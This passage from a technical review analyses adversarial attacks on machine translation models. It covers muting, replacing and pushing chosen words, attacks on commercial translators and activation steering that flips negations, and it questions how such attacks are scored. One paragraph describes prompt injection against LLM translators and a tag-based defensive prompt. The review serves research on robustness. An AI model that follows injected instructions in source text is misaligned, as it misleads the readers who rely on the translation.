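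That loss can be large, because sentence-level BLEU depends heavily on a few long matches. Suppose a translation and its reference are both 20 words long and share ten single words, five pairs of consecutive words, two triples and one run of four. The BLEU is 17 with a common form of smoothing, which keeps the score above zero when there are no matches of a given length. Suppose an attack then changes a word in the source, and the model correctly translates the change, replacing the second word of the run of four. Two pairs, both triples and the run of four no longer match the reference, and BLEU falls to 7. The attack counts as a success because the score has more than halved, even though the model has made no new mistake.

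### Sampling a hundred candidates

TransFool produces one altered sentence. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) instead describes an attack that finds a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position in the sentence. At the start, the original token is the most likely at each position. The attacker then adjusts the probabilities to raise the victim's loss while keeping the sentence similar to the original, as measured by a language model that accounts for context and gives rare words more weight.

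Picking a token at random would normally block the gradient, so the attacker uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which draws a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single one. The mixture's embedding changes smoothly with the token probabilities, so the attacker can compute a gradient. After 100 rounds, the attacker draws 100 real sentences from the distributions, translates them all and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score.

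The next table compares four attacks on Marian's English-to-French model. The results in the last row come from a different set of sentences, but the two older attacks performed almost the same on both sets.

| Attack | Success rate | Fall in BLEU | Fall in chrF | Source similarity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 37% | 36% | 16% | 0.82 | 19% |
| *Seq2Sick*, adapted | 27% | 21% | 16% | 0.75 | 14% |
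| TransFool | 69% | 57% | 23% | 0.85 | 14% |
| Relaxed optimisation | 72% | 68% | 26% | 0.85 | 12% |

Both newer attacks are clearly better than the older ones, but the measured damage depends on the metric. Michel and colleagues add source similarity to the fall in score, and by this measure TransFool gets 1.42 with BLEU but only 1.08 with chrF. The relaxed attack also has an advantage specifically on BLEU, because it picks the sentence with the worst BLEU out of 100. That low score will tend to reflect chance mismatches in wording as well as real mistranslation.

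The source also isn't always as natural as these similarities suggest. In an example that Sadrizadeh and colleagues call fluent, the "Migration and Integration working group" became the "Migration and Integration working Players". Low perplexity doesn't guarantee natural wording. In the TransFool experiments on this model, the *Seq2Sick* sentences had a slightly lower average perplexity than TransFool's (175 compared with 182), but one of them begins "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments".

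### Translating there and back

If an edit changes the meaning of the source, the old reference is no longer a fair standard. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed a test that does without it: translate the output back into the source language and see whether the altered sentence returns. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give the formula. Let g be a second model that translates back, and let sim be the BLEU score between two texts. The damage is

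D_source = [sim(x, g(f(x))) − sim(x', g(f(x')))] / sim(x, g(f(x)))

For example, if the original sentence has a similarity of 0.60 after round-trip translation and the altered one has 0.24, the damage is 0.6. The attack succeeds if the damage exceeds a chosen threshold. Changing "Oregon" to "Quebec" no longer counts as damage in itself, because a good pair of models will return "Quebec".

The drawback is that either model can cause the damage. Lai and colleagues show a Chinese sentence in which "huge" became "light". The victim translated it well, but the second model garbled it on the way back, so the test blamed the victim for an error it hadn't made. They therefore added a round trip that starts on the target side. With y' for the adversarial translation f(x'),

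D_target = [sim(y, f(g(y))) − sim(y', f(g(y')))] / sim(y, f(g(y)))

An attack now counts only if D_source is high and D_target is low. A low D_target suggests that the second model could handle y', so the error probably came from the victim. This filter selected more damaging examples. At its strictest setting, the victim's translations of them had an average BLEU of 8.0, compared with 11.2 without the filter.

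Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also reject successful attacks, because D_target depends on the victim as well as the second model. If the victim translates badly in the last step, D_target rises even though the second model translated well.

Neither test is good at catching words that the victim model copies instead of translating. When Marian translated the "working Players" sentence into German, it left "Migration and Integration Working Players" in English in the middle of the sentence. A second model would probably copy the phrase too, and the round trip would return it almost intact.

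### The case that translation models are robust

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They attacked Marian and mBART50 in several ways, including with gradients, a trained predictor of BLEU and simple typing errors. They varied the strength of each attack and found that the output mostly changed about as much as the input. In their view, that isn't a successful attack, because the model is faithfully translating a distorted sentence.

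Their measure is the similarity between the two inputs minus the similarity between the two outputs. It equals Michel and colleagues' S minus 1 if the model's original translation is the reference. On chrF, the gradient attack reached 0.13 at its best setting, and the typing errors reached 0.25. On BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's embeddings and tends to agree better with human judgment, every attack scored about zero.

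This seems to conflict with TransFool's success on more than 60% of sentences, but the two papers measured different things. TransFool rates changes to the input with a score designed to capture meaning, and changes to the output with BLEU, which a single changed word can halve. Burnyshev and colleagues use the same score for both, which is fairer. But they didn't test TransFool, and their conclusion is about typical attacks, not the worst that a determined attacker can find.

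Their scores can also hide real failures. One of their attacks turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", which a patient English reader can work out. The model was supposed to translate this into Russian but produced "arCs eggt myna empro ielsm to het glnoa", which is useless to a Russian reader. Because the input and output are both scrambled, an automatic score rates the damage to the translation as proportionate to the damage to the source.

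The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of their paper. If the attacker is limited to replacing words with similar ones, translations get only somewhat worse on average. Michel and colleagues and Burnyshev and colleagues both found that misspellings are more dangerous, because people can read them but models often mistranslate them.

### Training on adversarial inputs

The obvious defence is to train the model on attacks, paired with correct translations. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new character edits throughout training, which made it about three times slower. These are the BLEU scores of their German-to-English models on clean text and three kinds of damaged text:

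| Training data | Clean | Gradient-guided edits | Natural misspellings | Random scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 31.8 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| With random edits | 28.3 | 10.8 | 20.2 | 6.3 |
| With gradient-guided edits | 31.8 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 7.8 |
| With a mixture | 31.5 | 25.1 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

Training on gradient-guided edits recovered most of the lost quality. It did not lower quality on clean German text, and lowered it by less than one point on clean French and Czech text. It helped much less with natural misspellings and hardly at all with scrambling. The model in the last row did well on everything, but its training mixture included all three kinds of damage, so a defender who trains this way has to guess what attackers will do.

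Michel and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training also depends on whether the attacks preserve meaning. They trained word-based LSTM models on altered sentences paired with the original references. A French-to-English model trained only on sentences with character swaps lost 15.7% of its chrF under a swap attack, compared with 23.6% after ordinary training. Its chrF on clean text barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.6. Training on unconstrained replacements lowered the clean score to 53.4 and left the model slightly more vulnerable to swaps, with a loss of 25.7%. Unconstrained edits often change a sentence's meaning, so pairing the edited sentence with the original reference teaches the model a wrong translation. Mixing in the original sentences removed nearly all of the harm on clean text but did not remove the vulnerability to swaps.

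Lai and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reference too. When they replaced the Chinese word for "support" with the one for "oppose", a language model made the same change in the English reference. For English to French, training on such pairs raised BLEU on a test set of noisy real-world text from 35.0 to 36.4. Pairs selected with only the single round trip raised it to 35.7. The defence therefore also works on natural errors, but the gain is small compared with the gains against attacks the model was trained on.

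### Newer systems and large language models

Most of these experiments used models from before 2021. The rewriting attack by Zogaj and colleagues and the 2025 attack on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate, both described earlier, show that attacks can still make whole translations worse. But the rewriting attack was used against NLLB and Helsinki, which are dedicated translation models. A general-purpose language model might handle misspellings better because its training data contains so many.

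The evidence on large language models is less direct. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected real typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history and tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in six languages. All of them did worse on text with errors, and size was not the only factor in how much worse. The mT5 models, which have an encoder and a decoder, were the most robust. BLOOM and Falcon, which, like most current chat models, have only a decoder, were more vulnerable, especially at identifying names.

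*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) did test translation by inserting text in other languages into the input. Models with 3 and 7.2 billion parameters behaved much like smaller ones, although the larger models received less of the inserted text. Neither experiment shows how a much larger current model would translate a sentence that an attacker has optimised against it.

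## Targeted attacks that remove, replace or insert a chosen word

An attacker may want to control a single word of the translation. If w is a word in the original translation and k is a new word, there are three possible goals:

- Muting: w no longer appears in f(x').
- Replacing: k appears in f(x') at the place where w stood.
- Pushing: k, which was not in f(x), appears anywhere in f(x').

Changing "ouvert" (open) to "fermé" (closed) in the French bridge notice removes one word, inserts another and replaces the first with the second. But an attacker can also insert "fermé" without doing any harm. "Le pont est ouvert. Il est fermé aux camions" means that the bridge is open but closed to lorries, as the English notice says.

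Papers use the word "targeted" for different goals. Ebrahimi and colleagues use it only for replacing one word with another. Cheng and colleagues use it for pushing a chosen word into the translation, as does *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023). *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both pushing and muting (removing a chosen word). It also counts the "targeted flips" in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) as muting, although Wallace and colleagues designed them to replace one word with another.

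### Muting

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people could use muting to protect their privacy by making sensitive words harder to translate, and that an attacker could use it to corrupt a text by removing words like "not" or "joked".

The log-loss J(x, y) has one term for each word of the translation. To mute the word y_t, the attacker keeps only that word's term and looks for edits that maximise it:

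J(x, y_t) = −log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1. An edit that cuts the probability to 0.05 raises the loss to 3.0, and greedy decoding will normally pick another word. The attacker makes the most promising character edit, recomputes the gradients and repeats, changing at most 20% of the characters.

This loss ignores the rest of the sentence. An edit that removes "not" and ruins everything else can score as well as one that removes only "not". The other words are protected only by the test of success, which Ebrahimi and colleagues base on a perfect mute. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the adversarial translation, and T_p a copy of T in which UNK, a placeholder for an unknown word, replaces the target word. The attack succeeds if

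BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

They divide by the perfect mute's score because even a perfect mute differs from T by one word and so cannot score 100. A higher α requires the attacker to leave more of the sentence intact.

Suppose T is "Lorries may not cross the old bridge" and the attacker wants to mute "not". The perfect mute, "Lorries may UNK cross the old bridge", shares six of its seven words with T, four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. Its BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, or 48.9. Other outputs would get these ratios:

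| Adversarial translation | BLEU against T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries may now cross the old bridge | 48.9 | 1.00 |
| Lorries may cross the old bridge | 51.2 | 1.05 |
| Trucks may now cross the old bridge | 43.5 | 0.89 |
| Lorries may now cross the old road | 0 | 0 |
| Lorries may not cross the old bridge | 100 | 2.05 |

The second output scores higher than the "perfect" mute because deleting a word breaks fewer matches than replacing it. Changing "Lorries" to "Trucks" lowers the BLEU score only slightly, but changing the last word reduces it to zero, because that breaks the only run of four words the output still shared with T. Smoothing the BLEU score would reduce this effect. The formula also needs a second condition, because the attack in the last row fails completely but has the highest ratio in the table. Ebrahimi and colleagues report only the ratio, but presumably they also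 checked that the word was gone.

In one example, the attacker removes a swear word from a sentence about feminists. The end of the translation changes from "so damn, so damn, so damn" to "so much of all, so much of all that need to be". The ratio is 0.52, so the attack counts as a success if α is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

The earlier figures for translation from German (1.9 changed characters with gradients and 6.5 with random edits) cover every attack that removed the word, whatever happened to the rest of the sentence. The gap was similar for French (1.9 and 7.7) and Czech (1.5 and 5.3). The two methods took about the same time, because the attacker sent fewer queries with gradients but had to compute and sort them.

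### Muting a word without touching it

In the muting examples from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the attacker misspells the source word whose translation is supposed to disappear. For instance, when the German name "Auguste" is misspelled as "Afuiguste", the woman's name in the English translation changes from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". A human translator would also struggle with "Afuiguste".

Wu and colleagues set a harder task, in which the attacker may edit only the words around the chosen English word. The attack succeeds if the Chinese output contains none of the translations that a bilingual dictionary gives for the chosen word.

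Their loss also covers the whole output. Let H be the set of tokens in the dictionary translations, and z_t(h) the model's score for token h at step t. The attacker minimises

Σ_t Σ_{h ∈ H} max{ 0, z_t(h) − max_{w ∉ H} z_t(w) + μ }

A term in the loss reaches zero once the unwanted token's score is at least μ below that of the best alternative. Ebrahimi and colleagues' loss covers only one position, so a word could disappear there and reappear later in the sentence. This loss penalises the word wherever it appears. Two language models, one processing text forwards and one backwards, add penalties for unnatural wording.

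The attack edited about 12% of the sentence and succeeded on 82.8% of examples against an LSTM and 72.9% against a Transformer. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens succeeded on only 10.6% of examples against the Transformer, so the search matters. But the attack's success rate fell to 57.9% on a much larger set of nearly 54,000 examples from web text.

Wu and colleagues also required the altered sentence to be meaningful, since a word surrounded by nonsense may have no correct translation. People rated 100 of the altered sentences and found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless, so many of these successful attacks use sentences that an English reader would find odd.

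### Replacing

To replace a word, the attacker minimises the log-loss of the new word at the old word's position. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search over edits for this attack because it is their hardest. They measure success with the same ratio as before, except that the perfect output now has the new word in place of the old one.

The result depends heavily on which new word the attacker wants. Most of the tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary would make no sense at a given position, and the model gives them almost no probability. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore ranked the words by their probability at that position and used the n-th most likely as the target. With n = 2, the attacker only has to make the second most likely word the most likely.

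They report that attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often at n = 100 as at n = 2. To see why, suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.6, the runner-up 0.2 and the hundredth word 0.0001. To catch up with the first choice, the runner-up's probability has to rise by a factor of 3 relative to it, and the hundredth word's by a factor of 6,000. The larger increase normally takes more edits, each of which uses up part of the 20% limit and can disturb the rest of the translation.

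Two examples show that a less likely replacement can require heavier edits. Two character edits, from "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", replaced "feminist" in the translation with the second most likely word, "ruin", and left every other word unchanged. Replacing "competition" with its hundredth most likely alternative, "throwaway", required changing "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". The translation then read "A war is no longer a throwaway planet between states", with a ratio of 0.70.

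The n-th most likely test is useful for measuring how hard replacement is, but it's a poor model of a real attacker. Someone who wants to defame a therapist needs the word "psychopath" in the translation, wherever it ranks among the likely words.

### Flipping words on commercial translators

Wallace and colleagues took 200 news sentences whose German translation contained a word with a listed antonym, and tried to make the model output the antonym instead. Their loss is again the log-loss of the antonym at the original word's position. The attacker replaces whole source tokens, tests the 50 most promising candidates at each position, and stops once the antonym appears.

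Researchers could not compute gradients for the Google, Bing or Systran translation systems, so they prepared the attacks on models trained to imitate those systems and then tried the same inputs on the real ones.

| System | Success on the imitation | Tokens changed | Share of successes that also worked on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12% |
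| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all 200 sentences in which the attack worked on the real system: about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran.

The rates on the imitation models are higher than those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, but the test is easier. It does not require the rest of the translation to stay the same, and the attacker can swap whole words of the source instead of misspelling them. Antonyms are also easier targets than most words, because they usually fit the same position in a sentence. Wallace and colleagues were stricter in one respect, because they barred the attacker from putting the new word or its synonyms into the source, which would have made the "mistranslation" correct.

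In their best-known example, Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German. When they changed 100°F to 102°F, the German sentence gave the temperature as 22°C (about 72°F) instead of about 39°C. A German reader would wonder why anyone was dying at 22°C, but might not suspect the translation, because the German is fluent and only the number is wrong.

Another edit made Systran output "froh" (happy) instead of "grau" (grey) in a sentence about how someone felt about Hong Kong joining China. Google had made a similar mistake in 2019 without any attack, translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence on the same subject. Both attacks worked in April 2020, and the systems have changed since then.

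### Pushing

Cheng and colleagues give an example of what pushing could do. The German translation of "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order" contains the verb "hilft" (helps). If it contained "verhaftet" (arrests) instead, it would mean that the police had arrested the protesters. They use this example to explain their motive and did not obtain it in their experiments.

They build their loss in three steps. The first measures how far a keyword k is from being the model's choice at position t:

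h_t(k) = max{ −ε, max_{w ≠ k} z_t(w) − z_t(k) }

This loss reverses the no-overlap loss. The keyword must now score higher than every other candidate word, and ε again limits how much of the margin counts.

The second step lets the keyword appear anywhere, by using only the position where it is closest to winning:

L(k) = min_t h_t(k)

With several keywords, the attacker adds up their losses. Two keywords may then be closest to having the highest score at the same position, where only one can appear. Cheng and colleagues call this problem keyword collision. The third step therefore masks any position where a keyword already has the highest score, treating the loss there as infinite for the remaining keywords, so that the attack tries to place them at other positions.

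Suppose the original translation is "Le pont est ouvert aujourd'hui" (The bridge is open today), and the attacker wants it to contain both "fermé" (closed) and "inondé" (flooded). The scores below are invented and cover the last two positions. The example assumes that both keywords are further behind at every other position and that ε = 0.

| | Position 4, at first | Position 5, at first | Position 4, after an edit | Position 5, after an edit |
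|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | ouvert: 6 | aujourd'hui: 7 | ouvert: 5 | aujourd'hui: 7 |
| fermé | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| inondé | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

At first "fermé" trails by 1 at position 4 and by 4 at position 5, so its loss is 1. "Inondé" trails by 2 at position 4 and by 5 at position 5, so its loss is 2. The total loss is 3, and both losses come from position 4, which only one keyword can fill.

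After the edit, "fermé" ranks first at position 4, so its loss falls to 0. "Inondé" now trails it there by 1. Without the mask, the total loss would be 1, and the search would keep raising "inondé" at position 4, which would remove "fermé" from the translation if it succeeded. With the mask, "inondé" can only use position 5, where it trails by 5. The total loss rises to 5, but the search now leads to an output with both words.

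The formula that Cheng and colleagues print instead masks an occupied position for every keyword, including the one that occupies it. In the example, "fermé" would lose credit for position 4 and get a loss of 4 from position 5, as if the attacker wanted the word twice. They describe the mask as meant for the remaining keywords, and the calculation above follows that description.

### How many words can an attacker push?

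For the translation experiments, Cheng and colleagues picked random German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as keywords. An attack succeeded only if all of them appeared in the output. The last column gives the BLEU score of the altered English sentence against the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Keywords | Success rate | Words changed | BLEU of the altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
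| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

The sentences averaged 11.5 words, so forcing three keywords into the output meant changing almost half of the source. For summaries of news text, the success rate fell from over 99% with one keyword to between 37% and 43% with three. Summaries are short, which may leave too few positions for three unrelated words.

*Seq2Sick* constrains the attacker less than Ebrahimi and colleagues did, which helps explain why it can insert a random word every time while they rarely managed to insert the hundredth most likely one. Their attacker had to put the word at a fixed position and keep the rest of the translation. In *Seq2Sick* the keyword may appear anywhere and the other words may change freely. The attacker may also use any word of the source vocabulary, including words with unrelated meanings.

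To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attacker changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages." Cheng and colleagues note that the inserted words tend to occur together with the keywords in the training data. The attack exploits the associations the model has learned from that data, such as the one between "detectives" and "police".

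The evidence that the altered inputs keep their meaning is weak. A sentiment classifier put only 2.2% of 500 sentences in a different category after they were altered, but "north detectives is apprehended" can be as negative as the original without meaning the same thing. On one of the summarisation datasets, the average perplexity of the inputs rose from 102 to 160 when the attack targeted one keyword and to 352 when it targeted two.

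The 100% success rate was also measured on one kind of model, an LSTM that takes whole words as input. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a Transformer that takes pieces of words as input, and that the altered sentences resembled the originals less.

### Pushing with closer attention to the source

Sadrizadeh and colleagues wanted to push a keyword while keeping the source closer to the original. In each round, the attacker finds the position where the keyword k is closest to being the model's choice, as in *Seq2Sick*. Calling that position p, the attacker then minimises

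−log P(k at position p) + α L_Sim

The first part is the keyword's log-loss, and L_Sim is the same similarity term as in TransFool. The search is also the same, except that it stops when the keyword appears in the translation. The best position can change from round to round, and fixing it in advance made the attack succeed much less often. The attacker starts with α = 10, which strongly favours small changes, and if that fails, tries 4 and then 1.

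The attacks were tested on Marian models, with 1,000 sentences for each language. One keyword was the word for "war", "guerre" in French and "Krieg" in German. The others were the second, tenth and hundredth most likely tokens, each at the position where it was closest to being the most likely.

| Keyword | French | French, *Seq2Sick* | German | German, *Seq2Sick* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
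| 2nd most likely | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The new attack succeeded on more than 75% of sentences in every case. It was also faster, taking 8.2 seconds to insert "guerre" compared with 38.4 for *Seq2Sick*.

The hundredth most likely token was easier to insert into the translation than the second most likely, the opposite of what Ebrahimi and colleagues found for replacing words. Sadrizadeh and colleagues do not explain this. It may be partly because the attacker made larger changes for less likely keywords. For French, the similarity between the original and altered sentences fell from 0.91 for the second most likely token to 0.84 for the hundredth. The attacker also didn't have to keep the rest of the translation intact, which was much of the difficulty for Ebrahimi and colleagues.

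Another possible reason is that the attacker could add a source word that translates to the keyword. Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe no rule against this, whereas Wallace and colleagues banned it. An attacker who wants "guerre" in the French output could put "war" in the English input, and a correct translation would then contain "guerre". The 99.3% may include successes of this kind.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues show one example in which their attack got the keyword into the translation less directly. The sentence was about a "rescue package" and spending on "additional bureaucracy", and the keyword was "programme". *Seq2Sick* changed "package" to "Programs", which is almost the keyword. Their attack changed "bureaucracy" to a misspelt "workforce", and the model then translated "rescue package" as "programme de sauvetage" instead of "plan de sauvetage".

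Both French phrases are reasonable translations of "rescue package", so a French reader would lose nothing by the change. The attack changed the keyword's translation by altering an unrelated word, which is evidence that the model is unstable. The second most likely token will often be a synonym like this, because a good translation model gives high probabilities to several correct wordings.

### Which attack does the most harm?

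Ebrahimi and colleagues consider replacing a word in a translation much more dangerous than muting (removing) it, and also harder. This is true of most words. If an attack removes a name, the reader loses a piece of information, but replacing the name with a false accusation could get someone arrested.

Muting "not" makes the translation state the opposite of what the author wrote, and the attacker doesn't need to find a replacement word. The result usually still reads well, since most negated sentences are grammatical without the negation. Forcing an arbitrary keyword into the translation often produces nonsense that nobody will act on, such as "police have arrested a winter".

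A test that only checks whether one chosen word is missing could count an attack on negation as successful when the meaning has not changed. French usually marks negation with two words, as in "Les camions ne peuvent pas le traverser" (Lorries may not cross it). If an attack removes only "pas", the result is "Les camions ne peuvent le traverser", which is formal French for the same prohibition. To reverse the meaning, the attack must remove "ne" as well.

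The experiments provide little evidence of how easy it is to remove a negation from a translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues name "not" as an obvious target but give no separate success rate for it. Wu and colleagues excluded stop words (very common words such as "the"), and lists of these usually include "not". Wallace and colleagues came closer by choosing words with antonyms, since replacing "open" with "closed" can also reverse a sentence's meaning.

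### Negation in large language models

Current language models rarely lose a negation without an attack. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models kept negations almost perfectly when translating between English and French, Vietnamese or Chinese.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed negations by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They recorded the activations for 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were negated, and averaged the differences between the two versions to get a direction that represents negation. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model processes a negated sentence should produce an affirmative translation, and adding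 it for an affirmative sentence should produce a negated one.

Their test of success protects the rest of the sentence. The output must have the intended polarity, be in the right language, not be repetitive, and score at least 30 chrF against the model's own translation of the opposite sentence. For negation, that translation is a better reference than a sentence containing UNK because it is an actual example of what the attacker wants, although a threshold of 30 is lenient.

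Depending on the model and language, the method removed 74.5% to 100% of negations and added negations to 60% to 99% of affirmative sentences. It could also reverse a sentence's meaning without a word like "not", as when one model's translation changed from colleagues rarely ordering takeaway food to often ordering it.

This method requires access to the model's internals, so it is not an attack on the input. It shows that a small internal change can reverse a sentence and leave the rest recognisable. Someone who can only edit the text would have to find words that cause a similar change, and Nguyen and colleagues did not look for any.

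One of their control experiments suggests that removing a negation may be easier than adding one. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions made the models lose up to 8% of negations but never add any (medians over five random directions). Adding a negation therefore seems to require a specific change.

### Other routes to a chosen word

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the keyword attacks on a large language model used as a translator. The attack on commercial translators in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* was untargeted. Liu and colleagues recently made targeted attacks on speech, but they aimed to produce a sentence with a chosen meaning. They describe attackers who upload a video to mislead viewers through its automatic subtitles, or who play altered audio at an international conference.

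Language models also give attackers new places to put false information, because some systems look up relevant material and add it to the prompt before translating. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) examines such systems using test material that includes explanations a language model has rewritten to mean the opposite. Such an explanation could have the same effect as replacing a word, without changing the source text.

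An attacker could also tell the model what to write. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) put an instruction before a question, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. A similar instruction could instead name a word to omit or replace.

Developers can use the prompt to try to guard against instructions in the source text. One prompt in *BASIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against such instructions, puts the source between tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as literal text to translate. That would not stop the attacks of Cheng, Wallace or Sadrizadeh and their colleagues, because their altered sentences contain no instructions, only words that the model is supposed to translate.

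## When a targeted success is not a translation error

If an attacker changes "open" to "closed" in the English bridge notice, a correct French translation will contain "fermé" (closed). A test that checks the output only for that keyword will still count the attack as successful.

Such a test assumes that the change from x to x' is label-preserving, meaning that a correct translation of x is still correct for x'. If this holds, a word that would be wrong in a translation of x is also wrong in f(x'), and nobody has to work out how to translate x'.

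Wu and colleagues give two examples from English-to-Chinese translation. In one, the attacker adds 睡觉 (to sleep) to the output by adding "sleeping" to the source. In the other, the attacker removes 工作 (work) from the output by deleting "working" from the source. Both attacks count as successes under the usual tests, although the model made no mistake with either word.

One of Cheng and colleagues' examples in *Seq2Sick* has the same problem. The source was "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air at a moderately populated beach", and the German keywords were "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits). The attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes". "Hund" is now a correct translation of "dog", but nothing in the new sentence means "sits". If both keywords appeared, as the test of success requires, only "sitzt" was an error.

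Referring to their summarisation examples, Cheng and colleagues write that their attack does not just put the keyword into the source. But the attack replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops" to get "police arrest" into a summary about Boris Yeltsin's illness. The summary then said that Yeltsin stayed home after "police arrest". The model made up only the arrest, since "police" is a fair summary of "cops".

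### How often the assumption fails

Wu and colleagues measured the problem on 1,418 English news sentences, with one target word for each. The victim was a Transformer trained on 31 million English-Chinese sentence pairs. They used a bilingual dictionary to find invalid successes:

- A push is invalid if x' contains a dictionary translation of the keyword and x contained none.
- A mute is invalid if x contained a dictionary translation of the muted word and x' contains none.

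They tested *Seq2Sick* as a pushing attack and Targeted Flips, the antonym attack of Wallace and colleagues, as a muting attack. For comparison, they also tested random replacement of 30% of the tokens and a version of TextFooler, a word-substitution attack designed for text classifiers.

| Goal | Attack | Success rate | Invalid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | *Seq2Sick* | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
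| Pushing | TextFooler, adapted | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Muting | TextFooler, adapted | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Muting | Random replacement | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| Muting | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that are valid. So *Seq2Sick* drops from 59% to about 33%, and Targeted Flips from 46% to about 15%.

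This calculation takes the invalid percentages as shares of the successful attacks, not of all the sentences. Wu and colleagues don't state this, but their numbers make it almost certain. TextFooler's 0.85% success rate is 12 of the 1,418 sentences, and 25% of 12 is exactly 3. For Targeted Flips, the invalid percentage is higher than the success rate, which couldn't happen if both were shares of all the sentences and only successes could be invalid.

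Random replacement shows that a muting attack can succeed without causing a translation error. Its invalid successes make up about 35% of all the sentences (64.05% of 53.89%). Replacing 30% of the tokens at random changes any given word about 30% of the time, or more often if the word consists of several tokens. Most of these attacks therefore worked by accidentally deleting the source word. Random replacement never succeeded at pushing, which would require hitting on one particular word by chance.

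Oddly, Targeted Flips did worse than random replacement both before and after the correction. One reason may be that Wallace and colleagues designed it to replace a word with its antonym, which is harder than making the word disappear.

Judging Targeted Flips as a muting attack also hides some real errors. The attack on Google Translate that changed 100°F to 102°F in the source produced a German translation with 22°C. This is not a valid mute, because the attacker edited the number whose translation changed, but 22°C is wrong for both the original and the edited sentence. Wallace and colleagues kept the antonym and its synonyms out of the source, so an antonym in the output will usually be a mistake, even if the attacker has also removed the original word. The 15% is a reasonable estimate of how often Targeted Flips succeeds as a muting attack, but too low as an estimate of how often it causes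 a real error.

The dictionary test can also miss invalid attacks. If an attacker adds "puppy" to the source and the German output contains "Hund", the test will not flag the attack as invalid if its dictionary translates "Hund" only as "dog" and "hound".

### Rules for a valid mute

This is why Wu and colleagues set the stricter muting task described earlier. The attacker must leave the chosen source word unchanged, make every dictionary translation of it disappear from the output, and keep the altered sentence fluent and meaningful. These rules do not cover pushing.

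The test checks every dictionary translation because a word's meaning can change when the words around it change. "Working" is usually 工作 if it describes a person at their job, but it can be 作用 if it describes something having an effect. If the test checked only for 工作, an attacker could succeed by changing the subject of the sentence.

These rules don't require a human translation of the sentence, only a dictionary, which makes large tests practical.

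Wu and colleagues call their own attack TWGA (Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack). It looks for a probability distribution over possible replacements for each token, much like the relaxed optimisation attack on whole translations. It has four steps:

1. Make a table P with a row for each source token and a column for each of the roughly 48,000 tokens in the English vocabulary. In each row, the original token gets a fixed starting value and every other token gets zero.
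2. Add random noise g and turn each row into probabilities. The probability of token j at position i is exp((P_ij + g_ij)/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. A smaller τ concentrates the probability on fewer tokens.
3. Use gradients to adjust P so that it lowers L_adv/k + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. L_adv is the muting loss given earlier, and k is the number of dictionary translations. L₁ and L₂ are the penalties from the two language models. The rows for the protected word stay fixed.
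4. Draw new noise, take the most likely token in each row and translate the resulting sentence. Repeat up to 100 times, until the output contains none of the dictionary translations.

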